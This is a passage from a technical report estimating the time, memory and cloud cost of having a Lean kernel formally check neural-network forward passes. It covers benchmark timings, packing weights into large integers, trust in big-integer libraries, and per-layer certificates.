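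A balanced binary tree can reuse more than a list, because equal groups of weights can share storage wherever they occur in the model. With 8-bit weights there are only 65,536 different pairs, so the kernel stores each pair only once. Groups of four have 4.3 billion possible values, and nearly all the groups of four in a billion-weight model differ. Counting the nodes for groups of four and larger gives about 24 bytes per weight (derived, again for equally likely and independent values), compared with 64 bytes if no branches were shared. A trillion-weight model has so many groups of four that these repeat too, which reduces the memory to about 12 bytes per weight.

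Trees are also faster for looking up single entries. In the community test, which looked up each of 256 numbers in turn, kernel checking took 1.84 seconds with a list and 0.33 seconds with a binary tree (measured). A matrix product gains little from faster lookup because it goes through its weights in order. Choosing 16 of a layer's 896 experts does require lookup, but a small tree with one leaf per expert is enough.

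| Representation | Bytes per weight | 1 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights on a graphics processor | 1 | 1 GB | 1 TB |
| Rocq built-in array | 8 | 8 GB | 8 TB |
| Lean balanced tree, all equal terms shared | 24, or 12 for a trillion weights | 24 GB | 12 TB |
| Lean list, all equal terms shared | 32 | 32 GB | 32 TB |
| Rocq list, equal weights shared | 56 | 56 GB | 56 TB |
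| Lean list, only literals shared | 64 | 64 GB | 64 TB |

All kernel figures are derived from the assumed layouts.

A billion weights fit in a large workstation's memory under any of these layouts, but a trillion need a cluster or a very unusual single machine. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take between 90 and 179 TB as a Lean list (derived). They would take about 1.5 TB in Moonshot AI's 4-bit format, if every weight used it (derived).

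### From 782 KB to 3.5 GB

The file for the GF(3) matrix product has at most 18,500 lines. If each line became a 64-byte node, the nodes would take up only 1.2 MB (derived), so almost all of the official kernel's 3.5 GB must come from the computation.

The most likely cause is the kernel's caches. The official kernel stores the types it has inferred, the results of reductions, and pairs of terms it has found to be equal. These caches are indispensable for ordinary proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/repeated-subproblem"* compares two trees of depth 20 in which the same comparison comes up twice at every level. Caching reduces the work from about a million comparisons to about 20. The official kernel finishes the test in barely more than its start-up time (measured).

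Few results recur in a matrix product, but the kernel caches them all because it cannot determine in advance which ones will. The official kernel normally frees a node when nothing points to it any more. Cache entries are pointers, so everything in the caches stays in memory until the kernel finishes the declaration (a single definition or theorem) and discards the caches.

Substitution also takes memory. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/beta-ladder"* nests 2,000 functions and applies each to 0. A kernel that substitutes each 0 into everything below it copies the remaining functions at every step, making about 2 million copies in all (derived). A kernel can instead record each variable's value in a separate list and leave the term unchanged. The official kernel uses 526 MB on this test and nano-lean uses 48.5 MB (measured).

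Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/let-ladder"* poses the same problem with local abbreviations. The copying hardly matters in a forward pass that introduces one abbreviation per layer, since there are only a few dozen, but it could matter a great deal with one per neuron. In either case, the kernel doesn't copy the weights themselves, because a list of numbers contains no variables and the cached summary in each node lets the kernel skip such a term.

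Memory fills up much faster in some computations than in others. The last column below excludes the official kernel's startup time and memory.

| Test | Time (measured) | Peak memory (measured) | Average growth (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gf3-matrix-product | 1.82 s | 3.5 GB | 1,900 MB/s |
| magma-list-deep-n21 | 2.70 s | 688 MB | 220 MB/s |
| magma-list-deep-n36 | 35.5 s | 7.8 GB | 220 MB/s |
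| magma-list-pair-n21 | 18.6 s | 4.0 GB | 210 MB/s |
| ite-taken-branch | 19.4 s | 1.7 GB | 80 MB/s |
| grind-field-kernel-cancel | 25.8 s | 379 MB | 11 MB/s |
| loop-unfolded-once-bad | 14.2 s | 104 MB | under 1 MB/s |

Memory grows fastest in the matrix product, at 1,900 MB per second. At the central kernel rate of 10⁵ multiply-adds per second, that is 19 KB per multiply-add, or about 600 nodes (derived). At 265,000 multiply-adds per second, the upper limit from the file's size, it is still 7 KB.

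At the central rate, checking one image with the 784-512-512-10 network would then take about 13 GB, which is manageable. Checking one token with the billion-parameter transformer would take 19 TB, roughly 300 times the memory needed to store the weights, even at 64 bytes per weight. A machine with 1 TB of memory would fill up after about 9 minutes, with 5% of the token checked, although the whole token needs less than 3 hours of computing (all derived). If memory grew only as fast as in the magma tests, the token would still need about 2 TB.

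Memory use depends partly on the kernel's design. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* lists a peak of 111 MB on ite-taken-branch, a fifteenth of the official kernel's, with a run time 36% longer (measured). But vow-lean-kernel hits the time limit on the matrix product, so it isn't a model to follow for this task. Kiota finishes the matrix product but needs 4.0 GB, more than the official kernel.

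*Arena allocation for ITPs* (Chris B, 2020) describes an early version of nanoda, written for Lean 3, that puts terms in a block of memory and frees the whole block at once. Before adding a term, it checks whether an equal one already exists. It ran 3 to 4 times as fast as other checkers of the time and used less memory, but temporary terms pile up until the end of a proof. One proof about integer arithmetic left 6.3 million of them after 4 seconds (measured), and Chris B worried that some proof might one day produce 100 GB of garbage. Simon Hudon pointed out in the same discussion that a short proof with a heavy computation could do this too, and checking a forward pass involves a proof of this kind.

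Splitting the computation into many declarations lowers peak memory without requiring a new kernel. Each matrix row can have its own lemma, stating that the row times a given vector equals a given number. At 19 KB per multiply-add, a row of 2,048 weights needs 39 MB of working memory (derived), and the kernel can release most of it before the next row. One token through the billion-parameter model would need about 490,000 such lemmas, plus a proof that combines them. The lemmas refer to the weights by name, so the weights aren't stored twice. Peak memory is then close to the storage figure, and the total computing time stays roughly the same.

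### Lists against strings

A magma is a set with a binary operation, so a finite one can be written as a multiplication table. Lean Kernel Arena has several magma tests, and their names suggest that some store the table in a list and others in a string. We can't compare the two directly to see which takes less memory, because no list test has the same n, presumably the size of the table, as a string test. The list tests use 7, 21 and 36, and the string tests use 4 and 9.

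File sizes don't help the comparison, because both string files are 16.7 MB, far more than a 9 by 9 table could need, and so must consist mostly of library definitions. The two closest tests are magma-list-pair-n7, which took 1.71 seconds and 455 MB, and magma-string-pair-n9, which took 8.21 seconds and 1,008 MB (measured). Extending the trend of the list tests to n = 9 gives about 2.9 seconds and 0.7 GB (derived). The string test still looks slower, but an unknown part of its time is spent reading and checking a file 28 times as large. A fair comparison would need the same table, theorem and libraries in both versions.

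### Reading in the weights

An independent kernel has to read the weights from an export file before it can compute anything. On Mathlib's export file, the official kernel averages 2.9 MB per second and nano-lean 94 MB per second (derived). At an assumed 30 bytes of text per weight, the official kernel would take 119 days to read a trillion weights, and nano-lean would take 3.7 days.

Thirty bytes is too low an estimate. Each line contains its own number and the numbers of the expressions it refers to. In a file with a trillion entries, the line's own number and its reference to the rest of the list would have about 12 digits each, taking up about 24 of the 30 bytes. At one line per weight and Mathlib's average of 53 bytes per line, the times rise to 209 days and 6.5 days (derived).

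However, these rates include checking Mathlib's proofs, and a list of numbers needs hardly any checking. The init-prelude test, which contains Lean's most basic definitions, is a better guide. The official kernel processes its 3.6 MB in 380 milliseconds (measured), or about 10 MB per second without start-up, and nano-lean is 15 times as fast in total. At those speeds and 53 bytes per weight, a trillion weights take about 60 days with the official kernel or 4 days with nano-lean, and a billion take about an hour and a half or 6 minutes, respectively (derived).

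This overhead occurs once per run of the checker, however many tokens the run covers. Lean avoids it by saving finished files in a binary format that it can map straight into memory, so only a second, independent kernel would need the text. The binary file is about as large as the terms it stores, so a trillion-weight list would still occupy at least 32 TB of disk.

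## What would one forward pass cost at measured speeds?

At the central kernel rate, a 1,000-token pass through Kimi K3 would take one processor core about 33 years, and the core time would cost about $17,000 (derived). Both figures come from simple formulas:

processor time = multiply-adds ÷ r

memory = weights × bytes per weight + working memory

price = core-hours × price of a core-hour

The two previous sections estimated r and the bytes per weight. Based on the matrix product, working memory is about 1,900 MB for each second that the longest declaration takes to check (derived).

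### An example with r = 100,000

At 10⁵ multiply-adds per second, a billion take 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. A trillion take 116 days, or about 2,800 core-hours (derived). The billion-parameter transformer needs a billion multiply-adds for one token. A 1,000-token text needs slightly more than a trillion because of attention, which raises the time to 119 days.

The weights take up 64 GB at 64 bytes each. Splitting the check of one token into 5,000 declarations that take two seconds each reduces the working memory from 19 TB for a single declaration to 3.8 GB (derived).

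Google Cloud's *Spot VMs pricing* lists a small machine, c4-standard-2, at $0.058 an hour. It has 7 GiB of memory and two virtual CPUs, which are the two hardware threads of one core, so this is the price of a core-hour. The largest machine of the same type has 144 cores and 1,080 GiB of memory and costs $8.54 an hour, which is also about 6 cents per core-hour (derived). At that price, one token through the billion-parameter model costs 17 cents, and 1,000 tokens cost about $170.

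Google Cloud's *Compute Engine pricing* gives an on-demand price of $0.0445 per virtual CPU and $0.0051 per GB of memory, each per hour. At those rates the small machine costs 12 cents an hour, or 5.6 cents with a three-year commitment (derived). These prices exclude disks and network traffic, according to Google Cloud's *Compute Engine* page. Spot machines, which are spare capacity that Google can take back at short notice, are well suited to a proof made of many short declarations, because an interruption loses only the file that the kernel was working on.

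### The whole ladder

The times below are for one core and exclude start-up. The last column gives the price at the central rate, assuming 6 cents per core-hour. The price would be ten times higher at the slower rate and a tenth as much at the faster one.

| Network and input | Multiply-adds | r = 10⁴ | r = 10⁵ | r = 10⁶ | Price at r = 10⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-to-10 digit classifier, one image | 640 | 0.06 s | 0.006 s | 0.0006 s | under 0.01 cents |
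| 784-512-512-10 network, one image | 668,672 | 67 s | 6.7 s | 0.7 s | 0.01 cents |
| 1 billion parameters, one token | 10⁹ | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes | $0.17 |
| 1 billion parameters, 1,000 tokens | 1.03 × 10¹² | 3.3 years | 119 days | 12 days | $170 |
| Mistral Large 4 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro preview, one token | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ | 57 days | 5.7 days | 14 hours | $8 |
| Mistral Large 4 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro preview, 1,000 tokens | 4.9 × 10¹³ | 155 years | 16 years | 1.6 years | $8,200 |
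| Kimi K3, one token | 1.04 × 10¹¹ | 120 days | 12 days | 29 hours | $17 |
| Kimi K3, 1,000 tokens | 1.04 × 10¹⁴ | 330 years | 33 years | 3.3 years | $17,000 |

All times and prices are derived, and the billion-parameter model is assumed. At an assumed 10¹⁴ multiply-adds per second, a graphics processor would finish the work in the last row in about a second, so the kernel would take about a billion times as long at the central rate.

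### Does time grow in proportion to size?

The table extrapolates from tests that take less than two seconds to computations that would take decades. The extrapolation is valid only if doubling the work doubles the time. Two groups of results from the Lean Kernel Arena provide a test of this assumption, although neither involves a neural network.

One group consists of whole libraries, each with a great many declarations. Dividing the checking times in Breitner's results by the file sizes gives the time per gigabyte:

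| Library | File size (measured) | Official kernel, seconds per GB (derived) | nano-lean, seconds per GB (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| init | 0.33 GB | 202 | 12 |
| std | 0.56 GB | 199 | 11 |
| cslib | 2.3 GB | 246 | 10 |
| mathlib | 5.9 GB | 343 | 11 |

When the file grows 18-fold, nano-lean's time per gigabyte barely changes. The official kernel's time per gigabyte rises by 70%, perhaps because Mathlib has more of the proofs in which nano-lean can skip work. A kernel's checking time can therefore stay close to linear in file size as the number of declarations grows.

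The magma tests, which involve multiplication tables, include similar proofs at two sizes. From magma-list-deep-n21 to magma-list-deep-n36, the official kernel's time rises from 2.70 to 35.5 seconds (measured). After subtracting start-up and an allowance for reading the file, the larger test takes 14 times as long. For nano-lean and kefir, the same calculation gives about 10 times (derived). If the work grew tenfold, the official kernel became about a third slower per unit of work. On the other pair, magma-list-pair-n7 and n21, all three kernels take about 11 times as long on the larger test, so the slowdown does not always occur.

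If the slowdown in the first pair continued at the same pace as a single declaration grew to cover a whole token of the billion-parameter model, each multiply-add would take about three times as long as in the matrix test (derived). The total time would rise from 2.8 hours to more than 8, but the machine would run out of memory long before the declaration reached that size.

Splitting the proof into declarations about as large as the Arena's 1.8-second matrix product avoids this extrapolation, because the official kernel's speed was measured at that size. One token then needs about 5,600 declarations at the central rate (derived). Judging by the libraries, having that many declarations appears to add little to the time each one takes.

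### What breaks the proportion

Looking up weights by position in a list slows the check the most. At width 2,048 it multiplies the number of steps by about 1,000 (derived), and this factor doubles when the width doubles. Caches that keep growing within a declaration slow the check less, and deep recursion makes it fail.

Growing numbers would be a serious problem in a network that never rounds its results. Attention multiplies activations by other activations, so the number of digits can at least double in each layer. After 16 doublings, an 8-bit number would have 524,288 bits (derived). Scaling back to 8 bits between layers prevents this. Large numbers may also have slowed the exact arithmetic in *Computer certified efficient exact reals in Coq* (2011), which ran more slowly in Coq than in Haskell, an ordinary programming language. Laurent Théry suggested that the cause was Coq's fast integers,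 which switched to a less efficient representation above a certain size.

Loading the weights into the proof assistant can also take more than linear time. Cathcart Burn (2025), in *Help with understanding native_decide performance*, describes a 4 MB file containing a list of just under 4,000 entries. Lean's processing time seemed to grow with the square of the list's length, so Cathcart Burn split the list into 100 parts, which cuts the time by a factor of 100 if growth is quadratic (derived). Kyle Miller replied that elaboration was the cause and suggested writing a small program to build the term directly from the data. A model with a billion weights would need a program of this kind.

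Other effects make checking time grow more slowly than the network. For example, the official kernel takes 32 milliseconds to start, while the digit classifier's arithmetic takes 6.4 milliseconds at the central rate. Scaling the total time for that check up to a billion multiply-adds would give 17 hours instead of 2.8 (derived), because it would multiply the start-up time too.

The kernel can also reuse work across texts that begin the same way. In a typical language model, the values at each position depend only on that token and the earlier ones, so lemmas about a prompt hold for every reply to it. If a prompt has 900 tokens and each of ten replies has 100, the kernel has to check 1,900 tokens instead of 10,000.

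Kernels can also avoid computing a function twice. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/args-before-unfold"* applies the same slow function to 1,000 and to 999 + 1. A kernel that compares the arguments first needs about 1,000 steps, instead of about a million to evaluate both sides. The official kernel takes 40.3 milliseconds including start-up (measured), too little time for a million steps at the speed estimated earlier. This helps when joining layers, because if two terms apply the same layer to two descriptions of the same vector, the kernel can match the vectors without computing the layer again.

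### Checking on many machines

The layers of a forward pass can be checked in any order, although they have to be computed in sequence. An untrusted program first runs the model and records every intermediate value. The lemmas about matrix rows refer to these recorded values, so different machines can check the lemmas without waiting for earlier layers to be checked. If a recorded value is wrong, the lemma that should establish it fails.

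Running the check in parallel shortens the wait but leaves the cost almost unchanged. Google's 144-core machine would check 1,000 tokens of the billion-parameter model in 20 hours at the central rate, for the same $170. A thousand of those machines would check 1,000 tokens of Kimi K3 in 2 hours for about $17,000 (derived), if Google had that many available. The Arena's times are more useful for estimating the cost than the wait, because they don't reflect the time saved by running in parallel.

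A row of 2,048 weights takes 20 milliseconds to check at the central rate, so starting a new kernel process for every row would make the check 2.6 times as expensive (derived). Start-up adds little if each declaration takes two seconds to check and each process handles many declarations. A final proof has to connect all the lemmas, which adds 0.5% to the cost if each connection takes 10 milliseconds (assumed).

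Cathcart Burn used the same approach on a small scale, putting both the data and the proofs about it into separate files. Miller points out that a result in its own module can be used without running the computation again. But Lean does not recheck the files it imports, so the final theorem depends on every machine having run its kernel correctly. Anyone who doesn't want to trust those machines has to run the whole check again.

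Recording the values in advance also reduces the cost of memory, because a machine can load one group of rows from disk, check it for all 1,000 tokens, and then move on to the next group. It reads each weight once and needs little more than the 7 GiB that comes with the core. Kimi K3 takes up 90 TB as a Lean list even at 32 bytes per weight, and keeping all of it in memory would cost about $420 an hour at on-demand prices. Over the 33 years that one core needs, this comes to more than $120 million (derived).

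### Which inputs matter most

| Input | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a layer | lists in order, or lookup by position at width 2,048 | time × 1,000 |
| Kernel rate r | 10⁴ to 10⁶ | time × 100 |
| Number format | integers, or floating point in software | time × 25 |
| Processor speed | 6 billion or 2 billion instructions per second | time × 3 |
| Price of a core-hour | spot or on demand | price × 2 |
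| Bytes per weight in a Lean list | 32 or 64 | storage × 2 |
| Attention at 1,000 tokens | billion-parameter model | time + 3% |

The factors for number format and processor speed rest on assumed values, and the others are derived. The choice of definition has the largest effect, but whoever writes the proof controls it. Among the uncertain inputs, r matters most.

Timing the check of one small integer layer could narrow the range for r considerably and would replace most of the indirect reasoning behind it. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs needs 65,536 multiply-adds, so its check should take between 0.07 and 6.6 seconds (derived).

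The range also assumes a sensible choice of kernel. Of the 36 checkers in the Arena, 26 accept the matrix product. Kefir takes 0.76 seconds, tenet 14 seconds and nanoclo-fortran 107 seconds (derived from measured ratios), so the slowest takes about 140 times as long as the fastest.

The software version can also affect speed. Cathcart Burn's full proof took 5 minutes in one version of Lean and did not finish overnight in a later one (measured). That run used compiled evaluation, so the kernel did not cause the slowdown, but it is still a reason to re-time a small part of a check before renting a thousand machines.

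### Integers or floating point

At the floating-point rate of r/25 estimated earlier, with r at its central value, checking one token of the billion-parameter model would take 2.9 days instead of 2.8 hours. A 1,000-token text would take 8 years and cost $4,300. For Kimi K3, 1,000 tokens would take about 820 years and cost $430,000 (derived).

Lean offers no easy way around this. George and colleagues point out that using the fast built-in floats in the kernel would require extra axioms, each of which would have to be trusted. They also define a simpler version of 32-bit floating point, which rounds real numbers and leaves out infinities and other special values. It is meant for proofs about rounding, so running a network still requires the bit-level version.

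Measurements from Coq suggest how much number formats can affect speed. *Computer certified efficient exact reals in Coq* reports that a new implementation of exact real arithmetic was usually more than 100 times as fast as the old one in Coq, but only about 15 times as fast in Haskell. Unlike the old Coq version, the old Haskell version already used fast integers, so fast integers account for a factor of about 7 (derived). This comparison is 15 years old and does not involve neural networks, but it makes a factor of 25 for simulated floating point look plausible.

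### Results that hold at every rate

For integer networks, some conclusions hold for any r between 10⁴ and 10⁶. Checking the 784-512-512-10 network takes at most about a minute per image. Checking a 1,000-token pass through the billion-parameter transformer costs between $17 and $1,700 and takes the 144-core machine between 2 hours and 8 days (derived). Even at the lowest r, a research group could afford this demonstration if it were willing to write the integer version of the model and the proof.

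For Kimi K3, whether a check is affordable depends on r. A 1,000-token check costs $1,700 at the high rate, which many groups could pay, and $170,000 at the low rate, which would need dedicated funding. With software floating point, the range becomes $43,000 to $4.3 million (derived).

Routine checking of a large model's output is too expensive at every rate. Even at r = 10⁶, checking one token of Kimi K3 costs $1.70. A service that generates a billion tokens a day (assumed) would spend $1.7 billion a day to check them all (derived).

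## How much is saved by packing weights into large integers?

At the central rate, the kernel takes 10 microseconds per multiply-add and spends nearly all of that time handling terms. It does the arithmetic by calling a built-in function that accepts numbers of any size, so packing many weights into one large integer lets a single multiplication replace thousands.

### One number per column

Let W be a matrix of non-negative integers and x an input vector, so that output i is yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ·xⱼ. Choose a base B larger than any output can be, and store column j of the matrix as one number:

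Wⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ·Bⁱ

Multiplying each column by its input and adding up the results gives

Σⱼ xⱼ·Wⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢ·Bⁱ

Written in base B, the total has the outputs as its digits. Each digit position is called a slot.

Take a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (2, 4), the input (5, 6) and B = 100. The first column becomes 3 + 2·100 = 203 and the second 1 + 4·100 = 401. Then 5·203 + 6·401 = 3,421, and the two slots hold 21 and 34. Those are the right outputs, since 3·5 + 1·6 = 21 and 2·5 + 4·6 = 34. In Lean this could read:

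```
def dot : List Nat → List Nat → Nat
  | w :: ws, x :: xs => w * x + dot ws xs
  | _, _             => 0

example : dot [203, 401] [5, 6] = 3421 := rfl
```

One would define an ordinary dot product the same way. Only the data differ, so the kernel takes the same steps for each list entry as before.

The method fails if a slot overflows. With the input (50, 6), the outputs should be 156 and 124, but the total is 12,556, and its slots hold 56 and 125 because the 1 from 156 carries into the next slot.

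Mathematicians call this packing Kronecker substitution and use it mostly for polynomials. A packed column is a polynomial evaluated at B, with the column's entries as coefficients. *Faster polynomial multiplication via multipoint Kronecker substitution* (Harvey, 2007) describes the usual form, which is to evaluate both polynomials at a large number such as 10⁷, multiply the two integers, and read the coefficients of the product from its digits. The algebra system Magma multiplies some polynomials this way.

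*Simultaneous Modular Reduction and Kronecker Substitution for Small Finite Fields* (2008) packs both vectors, one of them in reverse, to obtain a whole dot product from one multiplication. For the first row above, 103 × 506 = 52,118, and the middle slot holds the answer, 21. With 4,096 entries, only one of the product's 8,191 slots would be useful, so packing columns takes much less computation for a matrix times a vector. *Computational linear algebra over finite fields* (2012) has an algorithm closer to the column method. It multiplies a packed matrix by an unpacked one, but packs together only as many entries as fit in one machine word, whereas a kernel's integers have no such limit.

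### Slots for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix

Suppose the weights and inputs are 8-bit numbers from 0 to 255. Each product is below 2¹⁶, and each output is a sum of 4,096 = 2¹² products, so it is below 2²⁸ and needs a 28-bit slot. *Faster polynomial multiplication over finite fields* (2014) gives the general slot width for a sum of n products of numbers below p as 2·log₂ p + log₂ n bits, which is also 28 here.

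A column then takes 4,096 × 28 = 114,688 bits, or 1,792 machine words of 64 bits. The kernel does 4,096 large multiplications instead of 16.8 million small ones. Each weight takes 3.5 bytes, compared with 32 to 64 in a Lean list, so a billion weights need 3.5 GB and Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion need 9.8 TB (all derived).

Smaller weights save little, because each slot has to hold a sum of products. With 4-bit weights, the slot shrinks only to 24 bits. K3's 4-bit weights need wider slots than that, because their scales differ from block to block. Products from different blocks have to be put on a common scale before they can be added, and each doubling of the spread between scales adds a bit to the slot.

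The proof needs a lemma that the slots hold the outputs if every weight and input is below 256. This lemma takes one general proof and no computation. The kernel must still check that the packed weights are in range, but it can check a whole column at once by taking the bitwise AND of the column and a mask that has a 1 in each of the upper 20 bits of every slot. If the result is zero, all 4,096 weights are below 256.

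Packing a list of weights inside the kernel would take about one multiply-add per weight, or 2.8 hours for a billion weights (derived). It is simpler to let an untrusted program do the packing and to define the model by its packed columns from the start.

### Negative weights

Trained weights are often negative, and a negative entry would borrow from the slot above it. The usual remedy is to add an offset, so weights from −128 to 127 are stored as Wᵢⱼ + 128. Every output is then too large by 128·Σⱼ xⱼ, which is the same for all rows and easy to subtract.

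For example, suppose the rows are (3, −1) and (−2, 4) and the offset is 5. The stored rows are then (8, 4) and (3, 9), and the packed columns are 308 and 904. With the input (5, 6), the total is 5·308 + 6·904 = 6,964, which has 64 in its lower two-digit slot and 69 in its upper one. Subtracting 5·(5 + 6) = 55 from each slot gives the correct outputs, 9 and 14. Negative inputs can have an offset too, which adds a second correction that depends only on the sum of each row's weights.

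The alternative is to allow signed slots and correct for borrowing when reading them. *Even faster integer multiplication* (2014) gives a rule for signed values that also requires 28 bits here (derived), so signed slots save no space. Offsets suit Lean better because its fast arithmetic covers only natural numbers. They also reduce the work needed for ReLU. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so removing the offset from an unpacked output also replaces a negative result with zero.

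### The packed rate

The time per column is the kernel's usual overhead for one list entry plus the time for arithmetic on 1,792 words. The overhead is 10 microseconds at the central rate, equivalent to 7–15 beta steps at the speed derived earlier from Lean Kernel Arena's Church numerals.

Published timings exist for GMP, the library the official kernel uses for large-number arithmetic. According to GMP's *15.8.2 Assembly Basics*, all its multiplications are built from repeated calls to two routines, one of which multiplies a long number by a single word and adds the result to another number. Torbjörn's *GMP on Intel Haswell* reports 2.3 processor cycles per word for this multiply-and-add routine, and 1.6 for multiplying without adding (measured). A comment in GMP's source file *aorsmul 1* lists 2.53 cycles per word for multiply-and-add on the later Broadwell and Skylake processors (measured).

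The kernel multiplies and adds in separate calls and must store each result as a new number. Assuming 2.5 cycles per word for the multiplication and another 2.5 for everything else, a column would take 8,960 cycles, or about 3 microseconds at 3 GHz.

| Unpacked rate r | Time per packed column | Packed multiply-adds per second | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 103 µs | 40 million | 4,000 times |
| 10⁵ | 13 µs | 320 million | 3,200 times |
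| 10⁶ | 4 µs | 1 billion | 1,000 times |

All of these figures are derived, and nobody appears to have timed a packed product in a kernel. The gain is smallest for the fastest kernel because the arithmetic doesn't speed up with the rest of the work. Under these assumptions, GMP limits the rate to about 1.4 billion per second, however fast the kernel is.

Taller columns bring the rate closer to that limit. The query, key and value matrices in attention all take the same input, so they can be stacked and packed as one taller matrix. Harvey's improvement on the basic method replaces one large multiplication with several smaller ones. This helps an ordinary program, but in a kernel each extra multiplication adds 10 microseconds of overhead.

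Packing also reduces working memory. Each column leaves behind a 14 KB product, a 14 KB running sum, and the 19 KB of terms estimated earlier for an unpacked multiply-add. If the kernel frees none of this memory, the whole matrix needs about 195 MB, compared with 319 GB for 16.8 million unpacked multiply-adds (derived).

There seems to be no published proof in which a kernel multiplies packed numbers to evaluate a matrix product, so this estimate may miss some overheads. There is a partial precedent in the discussion that Cathcart Burn started, where Kyle Miller suggests storing each row of a matrix as one natural number in some base, and mentions having done this once. In that method, the entries are unpacked before any arithmetic.

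### What has to be unpacked

Packing works for little in a transformer besides sums of products. The kernel has to unpack the values before applying an activation function, because the function treats each value according to its size. Normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, requires the square of every entry, and softmax requires an exponential for every score. Even a layer with none of these operations has to round its outputs back to 8 bits before the next layer can use them.

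Taking the slots out one at a time, by remainder and division, copies the rest of the large number at every step, which adds up to 29 MB for 4,096 slots. Repeatedly splitting the number in half until each slot is separate takes 12 rounds and copies about 170 KB in total (derived). Either way, the kernel still has to process 4,096 separate terms.

In the billion-parameter transformer, if each layer widens to four times its width and back, as is common, about 395,000 values per token must be unpacked, rounded and passed through a function (derived). This count includes normalisation but excludes the final 95,000 scores, which can stay packed because the theorem can state the packed total. If these steps take 10 natural-number operations per value (assumed), each value takes as long as 5 unpacked multiply-adds.

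The products inside attention can also be packed. One number can hold the same component of every earlier token's key, so a single multiplication contributes to all the scores. The values can be packed across the width of a head.

Exponentials are a bigger problem. At an assumed 100 multiply-adds each, they added only 2.5% to the unpacked work for 1,000 tokens, but with packing they would take 71 hours and everything else about 7 (derived). Breitner's idea of storing a table in one large number can reduce this work. If scores are 8-bit numbers and each table entry has 16 bits, the table is a 4,096-bit number. To look up the exponential of s, the kernel shifts the table right by 16·s bits and takes the remainder modulo 2¹⁶. Including unpacking and rounding, this should reduce each exponential to about 10 multiply-adds (assumed).

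| Part of a 1,000-token pass, billion-parameter model | Without packing | With packing |
|---|---|---|
| Products with weights | 116 days | 51 minutes |
| Products in attention | 3.8 days | 59 minutes |
| Unpacking, rounding, activation, normalisation | up to 5.5 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 256 million exponentials, from a table | 7.1 hours | 7.1 hours |
| **Total** | **120 days** | **14 hours** |

These times are derived for one core at r = 10⁵. Packing makes the products with weights more than 3,000 times as fast, but the whole computation only about 200 times as fast, because some of the work doesn't benefit from it. That work takes about 0.4% of the total time without packing and 87% with it, so the random checks of matrix products covered in a later section could save at most another eighth of the time.

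At 6 cents per core-hour, the packed pass costs 87 cents instead of $170. It takes about 6 days at r = 10⁴ and 1.6 hours at r = 10⁶ (derived). If packing reduced the time for Kimi K3 by the same factor (assumed), checking 1,000 tokens would take two months instead of 33 years and cost about $85. Most research groups could then afford a demonstration on a leading open model, but checking a billion tokens a day would still cost $85 million a day.

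The savings from packing do not apply to a model defined in floating point. Each floating-point number has its own exponent, so two numbers in the same slot may have to be shifted by different amounts before they can be added. Writing every 32-bit number as a multiple of the smallest positive one would avoid the shifts, but a slot for sums of 4,096 products would then need 566 bits, about 20 times as many as before (derived). The sum would also be exact, whereas a graphics processor rounds, so the theorem would be about a slightly different network.

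### Trust in the big-integer library

The saving depends on letting the kernel use a library for large numbers. The Coq proof in *A Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3)* (2019) needs no external library because it uses binary integers defined in the logic itself. Even computing 100 × 1,000 caused a stack overflow in Coq with the simpler unary representation, which counts up from zero.

With binary integers of this kind, packing would make the check slower. Multiplying a 28-bit slot by an 8-bit number and adding the result takes about 250 single-bit operations, while the unpacked multiply-add takes about 90 (derived). The gain from packing comes entirely from passing long numbers to fast code that the kernel doesn't check.

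An unpacked check also relies on built-in arithmetic, but only for small numbers. A packed check relies as well on the code that carries digits across thousands of words, where a bug might appear only for rare combinations of digits. In the discussion that Mr Proof started, Violeta Hernández asks whether the correctness of GMP is in effect an axiom of Lean, which is a fair description for a theorem checked only by the official kernel.

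Running nanoda as a second kernel removes most of this risk, because a false result would get through only if both integer libraries made the same mistake. Lean4lean, a separate kernel written in Lean, is less suitable because, as Robin Arnez points out, it uses the same shortcuts for large numbers as the official kernel. Henrik Böving adds that two libraries can share a bug if someone copied code from one to the other.

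Even if the libraries are correct, a kernel can call them for the wrong functions or in the wrong cases. Lean Kernel Arena has an invalid proof named nat-log2-not-native-bad, apparently aimed at kernels that wrongly treat the logarithm as built in, and one checker, tenet-jvm, accepts it. Four checkers reject nat-shift-huge, a valid proof whose name suggests very large shifts. Rejecting a valid proof does not make a checker unsound, but it matters here because unpacking relies on shifts.

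Another option is to verify the library. *A Why3 proof of GMP algorithms* (Rieu-Helft) describes a formally verified C library that uses many of GMP's algorithms. The library covers addition, subtraction, multiplication and division of natural numbers, which are most of what packing needs. A kernel built on it would no longer depend on unverified multiplication code, but would depend on the C compiler and on Why3, the tool used to verify the library.

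Running a second kernel roughly doubles the price if its library is not much slower than GMP. For the billion-parameter model, that means less than $2 for 1,000 tokens at the central rate (derived), so the cost does not justify relying on a single library.

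## Can a certificate replace recomputing the pass?

Packing reduces the work per multiply-add, but the kernel still carries out all of them. A certificate might let it skip some. An untrusted program produces the certificate, and a checker uses it to confirm a claim with less work than finding the answer would take.

### One theorem per layer

The simplest candidate is an activation trace, which lists every layer's activations. The untrusted program runs the model and records the vector that passes from each layer to the next. With two layers f₁ and f₂, input x, recorded vector a and output y, the proof in Lean could read:

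```
theorem layer₁ : f₁ x = a := rfl
theorem layer₂ : f₂ a = y := rfl

theorem pass : f₂ (f₁ x) = y :=
  (congrArg f₂ layer₁).trans layer₂
```

The first two theorems contain all the arithmetic. In the third, `congrArg` turns the first theorem into `f₂ (f₁ x) = f₂ a`, and `trans` joins the result to the second theorem. If `a` is a named definition, the kernel can match the two copies of `f₂ a` by name, without computing anything. The computation graphs of George and colleagues suit this method because they define each intermediate value exactly once, and later operations refer to that definition.

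For the billion-parameter transformer, the trace has 17 vectors of 2,048 values per token. Over 1,000 tokens that is 35 million values, which take 35 MB at one byte each or 1.1 GB as Lean lists (derived).

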